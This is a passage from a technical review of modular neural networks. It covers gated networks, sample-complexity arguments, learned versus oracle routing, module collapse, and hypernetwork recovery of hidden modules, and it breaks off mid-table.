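In one experiment, the training facts did not determine the law, and further training on them barely helped. Adding a single fact that joined the two ends of a known path determined it. After 2,000 more passes through the data, one-layer networks answered 77% of the withheld questions about $z$ correctly, and networks with two or three layers answered all of them. Without the extra fact, networks of all three depths averaged 11% or less. These networks have some reuse built in, though, because every fact about a relation uses the same displacement.

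### Networks with gates

A plain linear network uses all its weights for every input. Most practical networks are nonlinear, and many use ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever their total input is negative. Such a neuron is equivalent to a linear one with a gate that switches it on for some inputs and off for others. In *The Neural Race Reduction*, Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) used this equivalence to extend the linear theory to linear networks with gates set by hand.

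In the main task, the network has to connect each of $M$ input sources to each of $M$ output destinations, and all $M^2$ routes require the same mapping. The gates open one source and one destination at a time, and every route passes through a common hidden layer. A pathway through that layer can serve one route or many. A pathway that serves many routes learns faster because it receives updates from all of them, so the network learns a shared solution rather than a separate pathway for each route.

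Once training included about 40% of the routes, the network reliably learned the shared solution and could handle routes it had never trained on. The result held on altered versions of two standard image datasets, with 10,000 and 1,600 routes. It depended on small initial weights, as networks with large initial weights learned the trained routes just as well but failed on the others. Sharing helps in this task because every route needs the same mapping, whereas in the eight-object data sharing mixes reusable information with information about single objects.

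ReLU networks have to learn their own gates, and they don't necessarily divide themselves the way a designer would. *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) trained them on objects that appeared in three contexts, with some properties that applied in every context and others that applied in only one. The trained network had one group of neurons active in all three contexts and three groups each active in two. No neurons were specific to a single context, whereas a designer might have assigned one module to each. For this dataset, the paper proves that no other arrangement available to a ReLU network with one hidden layer learns as fast. With four or five contexts, each context-dependent group was active in all but one, so each group was shared by more contexts. Every object appeared in every context during training, so the study shows how these networks organize themselves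 but does not test new combinations.

Plain networks can specialize more sharply when different parts of the data have less in common. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer on data from 25 well-separated clusters, without cluster labels. In each cluster, the answer depended on a different input coordinate. They counted a neuron as specialized if its weights pointed almost entirely toward the features of one cluster. By this measure, 16% of active neurons were specialized in ReLU networks and 44% in ReGLU networks, which have multiplicative gates, compared with practically none in a baseline with randomized weight directions. About two-thirds of the specialized ReLU neurons and 96% of the specialized ReGLU neurons produced most of their activity in their own cluster. This specialization also reduces the training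 data needed compared with methods that look for one set of features for all clusters.

Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, found conditions under which a linear network learns both its modules and its gates. Each module is a single weight matrix, and the gates are the routing weights. The tasks alternate in blocks, and the network receives no signal of which task is current. The gates learn faster than the weight matrices, and penalties keep the gates nonnegative and their total size near 1.

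With two tasks and two modules, each module gradually came to match one task, and the gates switched between the modules. This specialization reinforces itself because gradient descent further opens the gate of whichever module fits the current task slightly better, which gives that module a larger share of the next update. Without the faster gates and the penalties, both modules relearned the current task in every block. After training on three tasks, the specialized network also adapted quickly to new tasks that were sums of two old ones. An undivided network with two linear layers developed a similar division when its second layer learned faster and had the penalties.

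Longer blocks produced more specialization for the same total training time. Standard training shuffles the examples, so it lacks one of the conditions that made this specialization possible.

Even built-in modules may not specialize as intended if later layers can compute the same functions. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) describes networks with modular blocks followed by fully connected layers. When the blocks were shallow, the fully connected layers learned part of the component functions, while deeper blocks learned the functions themselves.

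Training can also reward specialization directly. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) uses one training objective to concentrate the response to each input in a few groups of neurons, and another to encourage different inputs to use different groups. On two collections of photographs, individual groups came to respond to categories such as dogs or vehicles without being assigned them. With sparse training, each group could work on its own. Dense training also produced specialized groups, but they depended on one another, which would be a handicap in tasks that require combining modules in new ways.

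## How much training data a modular network needs

The rank argument gives the number of examples that a linear network needs for one particular problem, but it doesn't show how that number grows with the dimension of the input. *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) calculates this growth for one family of tasks. It concludes that the number of examples needed grows exponentially with input dimension for an undivided network, but not for a modular network that matches the task.

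### A target made of low-dimensional parts

In their set-up, the input $x$ is a list of $m$ numbers and the correct answer is a sum of $k$ functions:

$$y(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} y_i(U_i x)$$

Each $U_i$ is a projection, a $b \times m$ matrix of weights that turns the $m$ inputs into $b$ weighted sums, where $b$ is smaller than $m$. The $k$ functions $y_i$ are the task modules, and each depends only on its own $b$ sums. For example, with $m = 9$ and $b = 1$, one task module might depend only on the average of the nine inputs, and another only on the difference between the first two.

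The theory represents the monolithic network as

$$\hat{y}(x) = \sum_j \theta_j \phi_j(x)$$

where the features $\phi_j$ are fixed functions of the whole input and training adjusts only the parameters $\theta_j$. The features may be nonlinear, but the model is linear in its parameters, like the kernel models that Lippl and Stachenfeld studied. Most real networks also change their features during training. The approximation is best for very wide networks whose weights hardly move.

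Each training example gives one equation for the unknown parameters, so $n$ examples can determine at most $n$ of them. If the target depends on many more than $n$ features, the model will get part of it wrong. The number of examples needed therefore depends on how the target is spread over the features, which is called its spectrum. Boopathy and colleagues assume a spectrum in which the number of important features grows exponentially with $m$, so the number of examples must grow exponentially too.

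Such a spectrum could come from the way the number of features grows with the number of variables. Suppose five basic curves are enough to describe any relevant function of one variable. A function of two variables may then need every product of a curve in one variable and a curve in the other, which makes 25 features. A function of nine variables may need $5^9$, or 1,953,125 features.

The matched modular network has the same form as the target:

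$$\hat{y}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \hat{y}_i(\hat{U}_i x)$$

Each module in the modular network is a function of only $b$ variables and needs $5^b$ features, so nine modules with $b = 1$ need 45. Adding a tenth input multiplies the monolithic network's count by five but leaves the modular network's count at 45, as long as the number of modules stays the same. With $b = 2$, the nine modules would need 225 features. The modular network's count still grows exponentially, but with $b$ instead of the number of inputs, $m$.

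### What the theorems assume

The theorems assume that the model has a linear form, that the modules' outputs are summed, and that the spectrum has a given shape. They then derive the expected test error from the spectrum, the number of examples and the number of parameters. The assumed spectrum matters for the exponential result, because a target made of simple parts doesn't need an exponentially wide one. If the target is a polynomial of limited degree, the number of coefficients grows much more slowly than exponentially with the number of variables. A cubic polynomial has at most 286 coefficients in ten variables and 1,771 in twenty, so even a model with fixed features could learn it without exponentially many examples.

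In one of the regimes that the theory covers, the modular network's predicted test loss still contains a term that grows linearly with $m$. That is far better than exponential growth, but it means the predicted error is not "independent of the input dimension" in every regime. Some dependence is hard to avoid in practice, since each projection contains $b \times m$ weights that someone has to supply or the network has to learn.

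### Plain networks that learn their own features

The comparison also changes if the monolithic network can learn its features. Oko, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Learning sum of diverse features*, studied a very similar target:

$$f_*(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{M}} \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(\langle x, v_i \rangle)$$

Here each of the $M$ task modules depends on the input along a single direction $v_i$, so $b = 1$. The input has $d$ dimensions, each normally distributed, and every $f_i$ is a polynomial of degree $q$.

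A model with fixed features needs at least about $d^q$ examples to learn such polynomials. Oko and colleagues proved that an ordinary network with one hidden layer can learn a large class of them from about $Md^{p-1}$ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. The information exponent $p$, which is at most $q$, is the lowest nonzero degree that appears when $f_i$ is written as a sum of Hermite polynomials, a standard family for bell-curve data. With $d = 100$, $M = 10$, $q = 6$ and $p = 3$, the formulas give $10^{12}$ examples for the model with fixed features and $10^5$ for the network, ignoring constants.

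A rough calculation explains the second formula. A neuron starts with random weights, so its overlap with any $v_i$ is about $1/\sqrt{d}$. Training pulls the neuron toward $v_i$ with a strength proportional to that overlap to the power $p-1$, and the factor $1/\sqrt{M}$ in the target weakens the pull further. The number of examples needed to detect the pull amid random variation is about the inverse square of its strength, or $Md^{p-1}$.

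The closer a neuron gets to a direction, the more strongly training pulls it there. With enough neurons, some end up aligned with each task module's direction, so the undivided network develops specialized neurons without anyone assigning them. In the second stage of training, the network keeps these neurons fixed and learns only how to combine their outputs. The number of examples this stage needs depends on $M$ and the desired accuracy, but not directly on $d$. As with modular networks, nearly all the extra data that a larger input requires goes toward finding the right directions.

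The proof needs favourable conditions. The directions must be nearly at right angles to one another, and all the functions must have the same information exponent, which must be above 2. The training procedure is also simpler than the usual one, because it trains the layers one after the other and ignores interactions between neurons while the first layer is learning. Fewer than $Md^{p-1}$ examples may be enough. Oko and colleagues derived a lower limit that corresponds to about $Md^{p/2}$ examples, or $10^4$ in the example above, for methods that learn only from noisy averages of the answer multiplied by some function of the input.

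The exponential gap that Boopathy and colleagues derived is between fixed features and the right projections. It doesn't apply to every monolithic network, since some can learn the right projections during training with much less data than fixed features require. A network that starts with the right projections still needs less data, because it doesn't have to learn them.

### Finding the projections before ordinary training

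The designer of a modular network usually doesn't know the projections, so Boopathy and colleagues developed a learning rule that searches for them first and then trains the whole network in the ordinary way.

The rule uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two inputs are. For a candidate projection $\hat{U}$, it compares the training inputs after projection and puts the scores in a table $K$. If $y$ is the list of correct answers, the quantity

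$$y^\top K^{-1} y$$

is the smallest squared size of the parameters with which the corresponding kernel model could fit all the answers exactly. The rule adjusts the projections by gradient descent to make this quantity smaller.

A case with two training examples shows why this works. If their correct answers are 1 and −1, each input has a similarity of 1 with itself, and the similarity between the two inputs is $s$, then the quantity is $2/(1-s)$. It is 20 under a projection that makes the inputs look alike ($s = 0.9$) and about 2.2 under one that separates them ($s = 0.1$), because opposite answers are harder to fit when the inputs are similar. When both answers are 1, the quantity becomes $2/(1+s)$, which is smaller when the projection makes the inputs look alike. The rule therefore favours projections under which similar inputs have similar answers.

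This search can compare projections without first training a module for each one. In ordinary training, the projections and the modules change together, so a module may adapt to a poor projection before the projection improves. The rule does not determine the whole architecture, because the designer still has to choose the number of modules and how many dimensions each one receives, and the network still adds up their outputs.

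### Sine waves and combined photographs

Boopathy and colleagues first tested the rule on a target that is a sum of sine waves, each varying along its own direction in the input space. This task closely matches the theory. Even so, a modular network trained in the ordinary way did worse than the monolithic one, because training did not produce projections good enough to make use of its suitable architecture. The modular network did better than the monolithic one when it started from the projections produced by the rule.

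Sine waves may be especially hard for ordinary training. If a module's direction is slightly wrong, its wave drifts in and out of step with the true one across the input space, so small changes of direction may give little indication of how to correct it.

The second set of experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. In Compositional CIFAR-10, each input contains several of these photographs, and the network has to classify all of them. The design resembles the three-digit test of Jarvis and colleagues. Six photographs would allow a million combinations of classes, so a training set can include many examples of every class and still cover only a small fraction of the combinations.

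This makes it possible to test combinations that never occurred in training. *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* reports the following accuracies for unseen combinations and for inputs with added noise.

| Network | Unseen combinations | Noisy inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | 42.56% | 39.47% |
| Modular, ordinary training | 45.26% | 43.07% |
| Modular, with the learning rule | 49.90% | 46.95% |

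On unseen combinations, the modular architecture improved results by 2.7 percentage points, and the rule that helps the modules find their inputs added another 4.6. On noisy inputs, the two contributed about equally.

These gains are real but much smaller than an exponential difference in sample complexity might suggest, and the best network was still wrong about half the time. The task is also unusually easy to decompose, because each photograph occupies its own part of the input and doesn't affect the class of the others. An engineer who knew where each photograph was could cut up the input and run an ordinary image classifier on each piece. In most real images, objects appear in different places and overlap, so a fixed projection would not isolate them.

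### The cost of discovering the division

Another way to obtain modules is to start with an undivided network and encourage it to divide. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* describes an experiment with four inputs and four outputs, in which each output is a randomly generated nonlinear function of one input. The ideal network would contain four separate channels. A fully connected network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons learned the functions without forming such channels. It can do this in many ways because later layers can undo any mixing in earlier ones.

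Adding noise to the neurons during training changed the outcome, but only when the noise grew with a neuron's activity. In a network with one hidden layer, such noise increases the expected error by

$$\Delta L = \sigma^2 \sum_{o,h} W_{oh}^2\, |a_h|^{\alpha}$$

where $a_h$ is the activity of hidden neuron $h$, $W_{oh}$ is its weight to output $o$, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. The exponent $\alpha$ determines how quickly the noise grows with activity. When $\alpha$ is 0, the activity drops out and only the sum of squared weights remains, which is the same penalty as standard weight decay. Mixing the channels together need not increase that sum, so the penalty gives the network no reason to keep them apart.

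In Qian, Liang and Fiete's experiment, the network formed four distinct channels with $\alpha$ at 1 or 2. A linear network trained with $\alpha = 2$ did not, so the effect also seems to depend on nonlinear neurons. More noise made the channels more distinct but increased the error on the task. They therefore turned the formula into an ordinary penalty on weights and activity, which has a similar effect without the noise.

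With this method, the number of training examples needed for the modules to emerge still grew exponentially with the number of separate dimensions in the task. Networks that the researchers had divided beforehand learned the structure quickly and performed well far outside the range of their training data. In this case, then, the exponential amount of data was needed to discover how to divide the task rather than to learn it. Oko and colleagues showed that discovery doesn't always require so much data, but their network had to find directions in a sum of polynomials, which is a different problem from separating the channels of a deep network.

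Qian and colleagues compare this with the brain, where much of the modular organization appears early in development under the influence of evolution. An animal can benefit from these modules when it learns new tasks, without first discovering the division from its own experience.

### How much of the structure the designer has to know

A designer may know some things about how a task decomposes but not everything. For example, they may know that the task has parts, or which inputs belong together, without knowing what any part computes.

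*Neural Sculpting* (2023) uses tasks made up of smaller functions arranged in a hierarchy. These functions may take separate sets of inputs, and their outputs may feed into several functions higher up. Conventionally trained networks did not acquire a matching structure, even when they learned the task. The paper's method recovers the hierarchy by removing neurons and connections during training.

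Patil, Taylor and Dovrolis (2025), in *How Can Knowledge of a Task’s Modular Structure Improve Generalization*, took tasks whose simple modular structure they already knew and varied how much of it they built into the network. Their architectures ranged from dense networks, which assume nothing about the structure, to hierarchical modular networks that use the same module in several places. The designs drew on three kinds of knowledge:

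- that a neuron needs only some of the possible connections (sparsity)
- which connections belong to the same part of the task (modularity)
- which parts perform the same function and can share a module (reuse)

Reuse significantly improved both generalization and training efficiency. Its benefit was especially important when training data were scarce. Patil and colleagues attribute this to modules specializing more in one function and duplicating each other less.

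Different kinds of knowledge about a task can reduce the data a network needs by different amounts. In a task with eight binary inputs arranged in four pairs, for example, the network has to decide whether the two values in each pair differ, and then combine the four results. A dense network could treat all 256 possible inputs as separate cases. A designer who knows the pairs can build four modules, each with only four cases to learn. But these modules learn separately, so one of them may never receive a case that the others have received. If the designer also knows that all four pairs need the same comparison, a single module can handle every pair. It then has four pairs to learn from in each training example, and what it learns from a case in one position applies to the others.

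Sharing modules would also reduce the earlier count for the modular network of Boopathy and colleagues. Nine separate modules with five features each need 45 features. If all nine task modules applied the same function to different projections, one shared module would need five. Their theory doesn't require this repetition, so reuse would reduce the count further than dividing the input alone.

Sharing also helped in Saxe and colleagues' gated linear networks, where every route needed the same mapping. But it hurt generalization when D'Amario and colleagues made very different visual subtasks share one module. So a designer with partial knowledge gains most from knowing which functions repeat, and can lose accuracy by wrongly assuming that different functions are the same.

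## Networks given the right decomposition and networks that had to learn it

When designers don't know the parts of a task, they can still build a network out of modules and let training determine what each one does. Mittal and colleagues measured how much worse networks perform when they have to learn the decomposition this way. They trained about 20,000 networks on synthetic tasks whose parts were 2 to 32 known rules. Because they knew which rule produced each example, they could give some networks the correct, or oracle, decomposition and leave others to learn it.

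### Tasks built from known rules

In the simplest setting, each example has two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a label $c$ that selects one of $R$ rules:

$$c \sim \mathcal{U}\{1,\dots,R\}, \qquad x_1, x_2 \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1), \qquad y = \alpha_c x_1 + \beta_c x_2$$

All rules are equally likely, and the two inputs are drawn from a standard normal distribution. Each rule has its own coefficients, $\alpha_c$ and $\beta_c$, which stay fixed throughout a task. If rule 1 has the coefficients 2 and −1, and rule 2 has 0.5 and 1, then the inputs 3 and 4 give $2 \times 3 - 1 \times 4 = 2$ under rule 1 and $0.5 \times 3 + 1 \times 4 = 5.5$ under rule 2. The network has to predict $y$ in one version of the task and only the sign of $y$ in the other.

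Two more settings use sequences in which each position has its own rule label. In the attention setting, the rule determines which two other positions to look up and how to combine their values. In the recurrent setting, it determines how a hidden state changes from one step to the next.

Each setting has versions with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 rules. For each version, Mittal and colleagues made five tasks with different random coefficients and trained networks of five sizes on them, repeating every run five times.

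### Four networks and what separates them

| Network | Output | Source of the routing weights $p_m$ |
|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | $f(x,c)$ | None |
| Modular | $\sum_m p_m \hat{y}_m$ | Scores that the modules compute from the numbers and the label |
| Label-routed | $\sum_m p_m \hat{y}_m$ | A separate small network that receives only the label |
| Oracle | $\sum_m p_m \hat{y}_m$ | The true rule: 1 for its own module, 0 for the rest |

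All four networks receive the same inputs, including the label, and have roughly the same number of parameters. The number of modules always equals the number of rules. With enough capacity, the monolithic network can compute anything the modular network can, the modular network can compute anything the label-routed network can, and the label-routed network can compute anything the oracle can. The oracle can therefore outperform the others only if training finds a good solution more easily or the network uses its parameters more efficiently.

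Comparing the modular network with the monolithic one shows how much separate modules help when training has to divide the work between them. The label-routed network differs from the modular one only in that its router doesn't receive $x_1$ and $x_2$. Its router has exactly the information it needs, so any remaining gap between this network and the oracle comes from having to learn which module handles which rule.

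### Measuring collapse and specialization

Let $p(m)$ be module $m$'s average share of the routing weight. If the modules divide the work evenly, each has a share of $1/R$. One collapse measure adds up the shortfalls from that share, and the other looks only at the least-used module:

$$C_{\text{avg}} = \frac{R}{R-1}\sum_{m=1}^{R}\max\left(0, \tfrac{1}{R}-p(m)\right), \qquad C_{\text{worst}} = 1 - R\,\min_m p(m)$$

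Both measures run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Suppose four modules have shares of 25%, 25%, 0% and 50%. Only the third falls short of 25%, so $C_{\text{avg}} = \frac{4}{3} \times 0.25 \approx 0.33$. Its share is zero, so $C_{\text{worst}} = 1 - 4 \times 0 = 1$. $C_{\text{worst}}$ is at its maximum whenever a module goes unused, however well the others divide the work.

Neither measure shows whether the modules do different jobs. For that, Mittal and colleagues used three measures of specialization, on which lower is again better. Alignment starts from a table $A$, whose entry $A_{rm}$ is the weight that module $m$ receives on examples of rule $r$. It is the distance from this table to the nearest one-to-one assignment $P$ of modules to rules:

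$$S_{\text{align}} = \min_{P} d(A, P)$$

where $d$ adds up the differences between entries and rescales the total. The second measure uses mutual information, or how much the choice of module reveals about the rule:

$$S_{\text{info}} = 1 - \frac{1}{\log R}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(m,r)}{p(m)\,p(r)}\right]$$

In the four-module example, suppose the first two modules each serve one rule and the fourth serves the other two rules. Knowing which module is used then provides 1.5 of the 2 bits needed to identify the rule, so $S_{\text{info}}$ is 0.25. If every module instead contributed a quarter of the output on every rule, both collapse measures would be 0, their best value, but $S_{\text{info}}$ would be 1, its worst.

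The third measure, adaptation, makes some rules more common than others and checks whether module use changes to match:

$$S_{\text{adapt}} = \text{average of } \big(|f_1 - s_1| + |f_2 - s_2| + \dots + |f_R - s_R|\big)$$

Here $f_i$ is the frequency of the $i$-th rarest rule, $s_i$ is the share of the $i$-th least-used module, and the average is over many random sets of rule frequencies.

### What the comparisons found

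On data like the training data, the oracle did best in 61.4% of 1,000 comparisons, the label-routed network in 20.5%, the monolithic network in 10.8% and the ordinary modular network in 7.3%. When only the last two were compared, the modular network did better 59.6% of the time, usually by a small margin.

The results differ greatly between settings, which that overall figure doesn't show. The last column of the table below gives results on altered inputs, where the numbers had twice the variance and, in the two sequence settings, the sequences had 30 positions instead of 10.

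| Setting and answer required | Oracle best of the four | Modular beats monolithic | Modular beats monolithic, altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two numbers, sign | 76.0% | 89.6% | 83.2% |
| Two numbers, value | 64.8% | 76.8% | 100% |
| Attention, sign | 61.2% | 69.6% | 76.4% |
| Attention, value | 42.8% | 51.6% | 44.4% |
| Recurrent, sign | 64.8% | 54.4% | 53.6% |
| Recurrent, value | 77.6% | 13.6% | 5.6% |

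In the last row, the oracle won most often, so the right decomposition was very useful there. The network that had to learn its routing nearly always lost to the monolithic one, so having modules without the right decomposition was worse than having none. But on altered inputs in the attention setting with values, the label-routed network won more comparisons than the oracle (42.4% versus 34.4%).

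These percentages count wins but don't measure their size, which depended heavily on the number of rules. In the recurrent setting with signs, nearly all error rates with two rules were around 2% or lower, which left little room for improvement. With 32 rules, error rates varied by roughly 20 percentage points across the different networks and sizes. Perfect specialization helped most when there were many rules. With only a few, monolithic networks often did about as well as the others and sometimes better. The oracle also trained faster.

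Collapse and poor specialization both worsened as the number of rules increased. Giving the router only the label helped a little. That network still collapsed and specialized far less than the oracle, even though its router could have solved the problem by copying the label.

A calculation suggests why more rules make this harder. If each of $R$ rules were assigned at random to one of $R$ modules, the chance that every module got a rule would be $R!/R^R$. This is 50% for two rules, 9% for four, and less than one in a trillion for 32. Training isn't random, but with 32 rules it has to do far better than chance to avoid collapse.

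### Why training gets stuck

Rosenbaum, Cases and colleagues (2019), in *Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation*, had already described how such failures arise. They studied networks in which a router picks one module at a time, and each module works on the output of the one before. At the start of training, the modules compute nothing useful, so the router has no basis for choosing among them. But the modules can't specialize until the router sends them consistent examples. Rosenbaum and colleagues call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem and found that some networks never overcame it.

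Collapse follows when one module gets an early lead. The router chooses it more often, so it gets more training, improves, and is chosen more often still. Rosenbaum and colleagues illustrate this with points scattered around two straight lines. Suppose half the points follow $y = x$ and half follow $y = 3x$, and two modules start with slopes of 1.8 and −2. The first module has the smaller error on both lines, so it receives all the points and settles at a slope of 2. Its squared error is then $x^2$ on both lines, while the other module's is $9x^2$ on one and $25x^2$ on the other, so the router keeps choosing the first. The ideal solution gives each module one line, but to reach it the router would have to keep choosing a worse module until that module improved.

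The networks of Mittal and colleagues blend all the modules instead of picking one, but early leads matter there too. Suppose the routing weights come from scores $z_m$ through the usual softmax function, which makes them positive and makes them add up to 1. With a squared error, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat{y}_m} = p_m(\hat{y}-y), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_m} = p_m(\hat{y}_m-\hat{y})(\hat{y}-y)$$

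A module's training signal and the gradient of its score are both multiplied by its weight, $p_m$. A module with a weight of 0.01 therefore gets a training signal 90 times weaker than one with a weight of 0.9, and its score also changes slowly, so it stays behind. Adam, the optimizer in these experiments, rescales each parameter's updates and should offset some of this, but each module would still learn mainly from the examples on which it already has a high weight.

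Training also puts little direct pressure on a network to separate the rules. Different assignments of work to modules can fit the data about equally well, which Sandbrink and colleagues call the "identification problem". In the 2022 networks, every module receives the rule label, so a single module can learn two rules and use the label to switch between them. Sharing a module this way uses some capacity, but it produces no error that would lead training to separate the rules. In the SQOOP experiments, too, the learned layout stayed close to its starting point when both layouts could fit the few training questions.

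Rosenbaum and colleagues also found the opposite failure, in which the router has too much freedom. Suppose three modules multiply their input by 3, 0.1 and 0.8, and the router can apply up to three of them in a row. This gives 19 slopes from three parameters. If the router can choose a different slope for each small group of points, it can fit the noise around what is really a single line. A router therefore has to separate the examples that need different treatment and keep the rest together.

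Information about the task made a large difference in their experiments. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, they treated each broad category of five classes as a task. A router that received the category learned well. Without the category, a single router reused at every step did no better than chance. Giving each layer its own router allowed some training methods to learn, but these routers ended up about 30% below the ones that received the category. They also did worse than a network with no routing, even when the routers had collapsed onto a single path.

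### Limits of the benchmark

Mittal and colleagues drew new examples at every training step, so the networks never ran short of data. Theory predicts that modules help most when data is limited, since a modular network may need fewer examples than a monolithic one. But limited data would also allow the overfitting that Rosenbaum and colleagues describe, which would hurt learned routing. The gap between the modular and monolithic networks could therefore widen or narrow with less data.

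Setting the number of modules equal to the number of rules favors the modular networks, because designers seldom know that number. It also makes collapse more harmful, because there are no spare modules. Mittal and colleagues didn't tune the training settings for each network, and they say that well-tuned systems might behave differently. All the learned routers blended modules, so the results don't cover routers that select only one.

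The changes to the inputs were mild. Doubling the variance makes the numbers about 1.4 times as large on average, and the sequence tests changed the length from 10 to 3, 5, 20 or 30 positions. Mittal and colleagues note that results on these tests often closely tracked results on ordinary data. They suggest withholding particular combinations of rules in future work.

In the two-number setting, each example uses one rule, so there is nothing to recombine. The recurrent setting comes closest to a test of new combinations. With 32 rules and 10 steps, there are about $10^{15}$ possible rule sequences, and training covered at most 128 million of them, so nearly every test sequence was new. Learned modules had no consistent advantage in this setting. But every pair of neighbouring rules would have occurred many times in training, which makes the test far easier than SQOOP, where each object had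 only one partner in training.

### Attempts to close the gap

None of the later studies reran the 2022 benchmark, so there is no single figure for how much of the gap remains. Some did use real data to compare learned routing with routing by known labels.

Muqeeth, Liu and Raffel (2023), in *Soft Merging of Experts with Adaptive Routing*, started from the problem of choosing a single module. A small change in the router's scores usually leaves the choice unchanged, so ordinary gradient descent can't work out how to improve it, and researchers rely on approximations. Their method, SMEAR, avoids the choice by averaging the modules' parameters:

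$$\bar{f}\left(u,\ \sum_i p_i\,\theta_i\right)$$

Here $u$ is the input to the modules, $\theta_i$ are the parameters of module $i$, and $p_i$ is its routing weight. The network runs one merged module, which takes about as much compute as one ordinary module, and the router's gradients are exact.

Small modules were added to two pretrained networks. One was a language model, tested on eight datasets from GLUE, a collection of English comprehension tasks. The other was an image classifier, tested on DomainNet, a set of images of the same kinds of object in six styles, including sketches and photographs.

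| Average score | GLUE | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|
| One undivided module with as many parameters as all the others together | 80.2 | 60.8 |
| Learned choice of one module | 78.2 | 60.0 |
| Routing by dataset or style label | 78.5 | 61.4 |
| SMEAR | 81.6 | 62.0 |
| Weighted average of all modules' outputs | 81.7 | 62.9 |

SMEAR scored higher than routing by labels, which had outperformed other learned routing. Its lead over the undivided module on GLUE is less certain, because about 90% of it comes from one dataset, on judging whether sentences are grammatical, where scores varied widely between runs. Its lead on DomainNet is smaller but well outside the variation between runs.

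The method in the last row of the table uses the same formula as the modular network of Mittal and colleagues, and it also beat routing by labels. This is consistent with the 2022 result because a dataset label isn't an oracle decomposition. Two GLUE datasets may need many of the same skills, and strict routing by label prevents training on one from improving the module used for the other. One of SMEAR's routers sent three datasets that all involve comparing pairs of sentences to the same modules. The approximations needed for choosing a single module also can't explain the 2022 failures, since those networks never made such a choice.

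Other remedies break the circular dependence between router and modules. Rosenbaum and colleagues found that making the router learn more slowly often steadied early training. Sandbrink and colleagues instead made the gates learn faster, but their gates don't depend on the input and have to readjust whenever the task changes. They tried this only in linear networks and in a small image network that switched between two tasks. The rule in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* finds each module's inputs before ordinary training begins.

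Designers can also penalize collapse directly, as developers of large models do when they balance the load between modules. Muqeeth and colleagues left out such a penalty because it tended to hurt performance on GLUE, where the largest datasets are about a thousand times the size of the smallest. Balance also doesn't guarantee specialization, since random routing is perfectly balanced. *Independent Modular Networks* (2023) adds that several modules in regular use may have learned the same concept, which can't be detected from usage figures.

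Specialization doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, groups of neurons specialized, and two independent runs divided the classes in similar ways, but accuracy was about the same as in a network without modules. *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (2025) proves that gradient-based training can lead modules with a learned router to discover hidden clusters in the data.

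A network came closest to matching an oracle when its modules were trained before its router. *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts* (Lotfi, Caccia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model with 2.8 billion parameters and ten small add-on modules. An earlier team, including two of the same researchers, had trained each module on a known cluster of related tasks, from 256 tasks in total. Lotfi and colleagues then trained a router that was given the text but not the task's name. The router did better than every fixed way of combining the modules and slightly worse than an oracle that always picked the module for the right cluster. A single add-on module trained on all 256 tasks did worse than any of the combinations, but it had fewer parameters than the ten modules together.

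This suggests that learning to route is much easier once the modules already do different things. But the division of labour had been discovered beforehand with the help of task names, and discovering it was the hard part of the 2022 problem. The tests also used the same 256 tasks as training, so they didn't measure performance on new combinations.

Even task names were an imperfect guide to the best division. In a larger library with one module per task, for 58 of the 256 tasks, the module trained on that task was not the best one available. An oracle that picked among the ten cluster modules also did better than one that picked each task's own module. So on real data, a network that performs as well as routing by task name may still fall short of the best decomposition.

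## Recovering hidden modules from examples alone

The networks in Mittal and colleagues' experiments received a label for the rule behind each example and still often failed to use a separate module for each rule. Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering modular solutions that generalize compositionally*, trained networks on only inputs and correct answers, and each task could combine several hidden modules. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a network that fits its training tasks perfectly must have recovered those modules well enough to solve every other combination of them.

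### A teacher made of weight modules

The modular architecture in this work is a hypernetwork, which is a network that produces the weights of another network. The second network then processes the data. A linear hypernetwork stores $M$ sets of weights, $\Theta^{(1)}$ to $\Theta^{(M)}$, and mixes them in proportions $z^{(1)}$ to $z^{(M)}$:

$$W(z) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} z^{(m)}\,\Theta^{(m)}$$

The result becomes the first layer of a small network with $h$ hidden units:

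$$f(x, z) = a^\top \psi\big(W(z)\,x\big)$$

Here $\psi$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, and $a$ contains output weights shared by all tasks. As in SMEAR, the model mixes the modules' weights before any data passes through. The modules therefore interact, and the output for a blend of two modules is generally not the sum of their separate outputs.

One such network, the teacher, generates all the data. Each task is one mixture of the teacher's modules. For example, $z = (0.6, 0.7, 0, 0, 0, 0)$ blends the first two of six modules. A second hypernetwork, the student, has to imitate the teacher on many tasks without access to the mixtures. For each task, the student uses gradient descent to find the mixture of its own modules that best fits the examples. Training then adjusts the student's modules to reduce the remaining error across tasks.

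At test time the modules stay fixed, and the student must use examples of a new task to work out a mixture of them. This makes the test easier in one respect than SQOOP, where the networks had to answer questions about a new pair without seeing any examples of it.

### Six modules and a missing link

Suppose the teacher has six modules, and each training task blends modules 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, or 5 and 6. Together, these tasks include every module. But even a student that has unlimited examples and fits all of the tasks perfectly will probably fail on a blend of modules 1 and 6.

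The reason is that reordering a network's hidden units doesn't change its output, so the student can store different modules with their units in different orders. In a smaller example of this, the teacher has two modules, two hidden units and four inputs, and all the output weights are 1. The table shows which input each unit reads.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, module 1 | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
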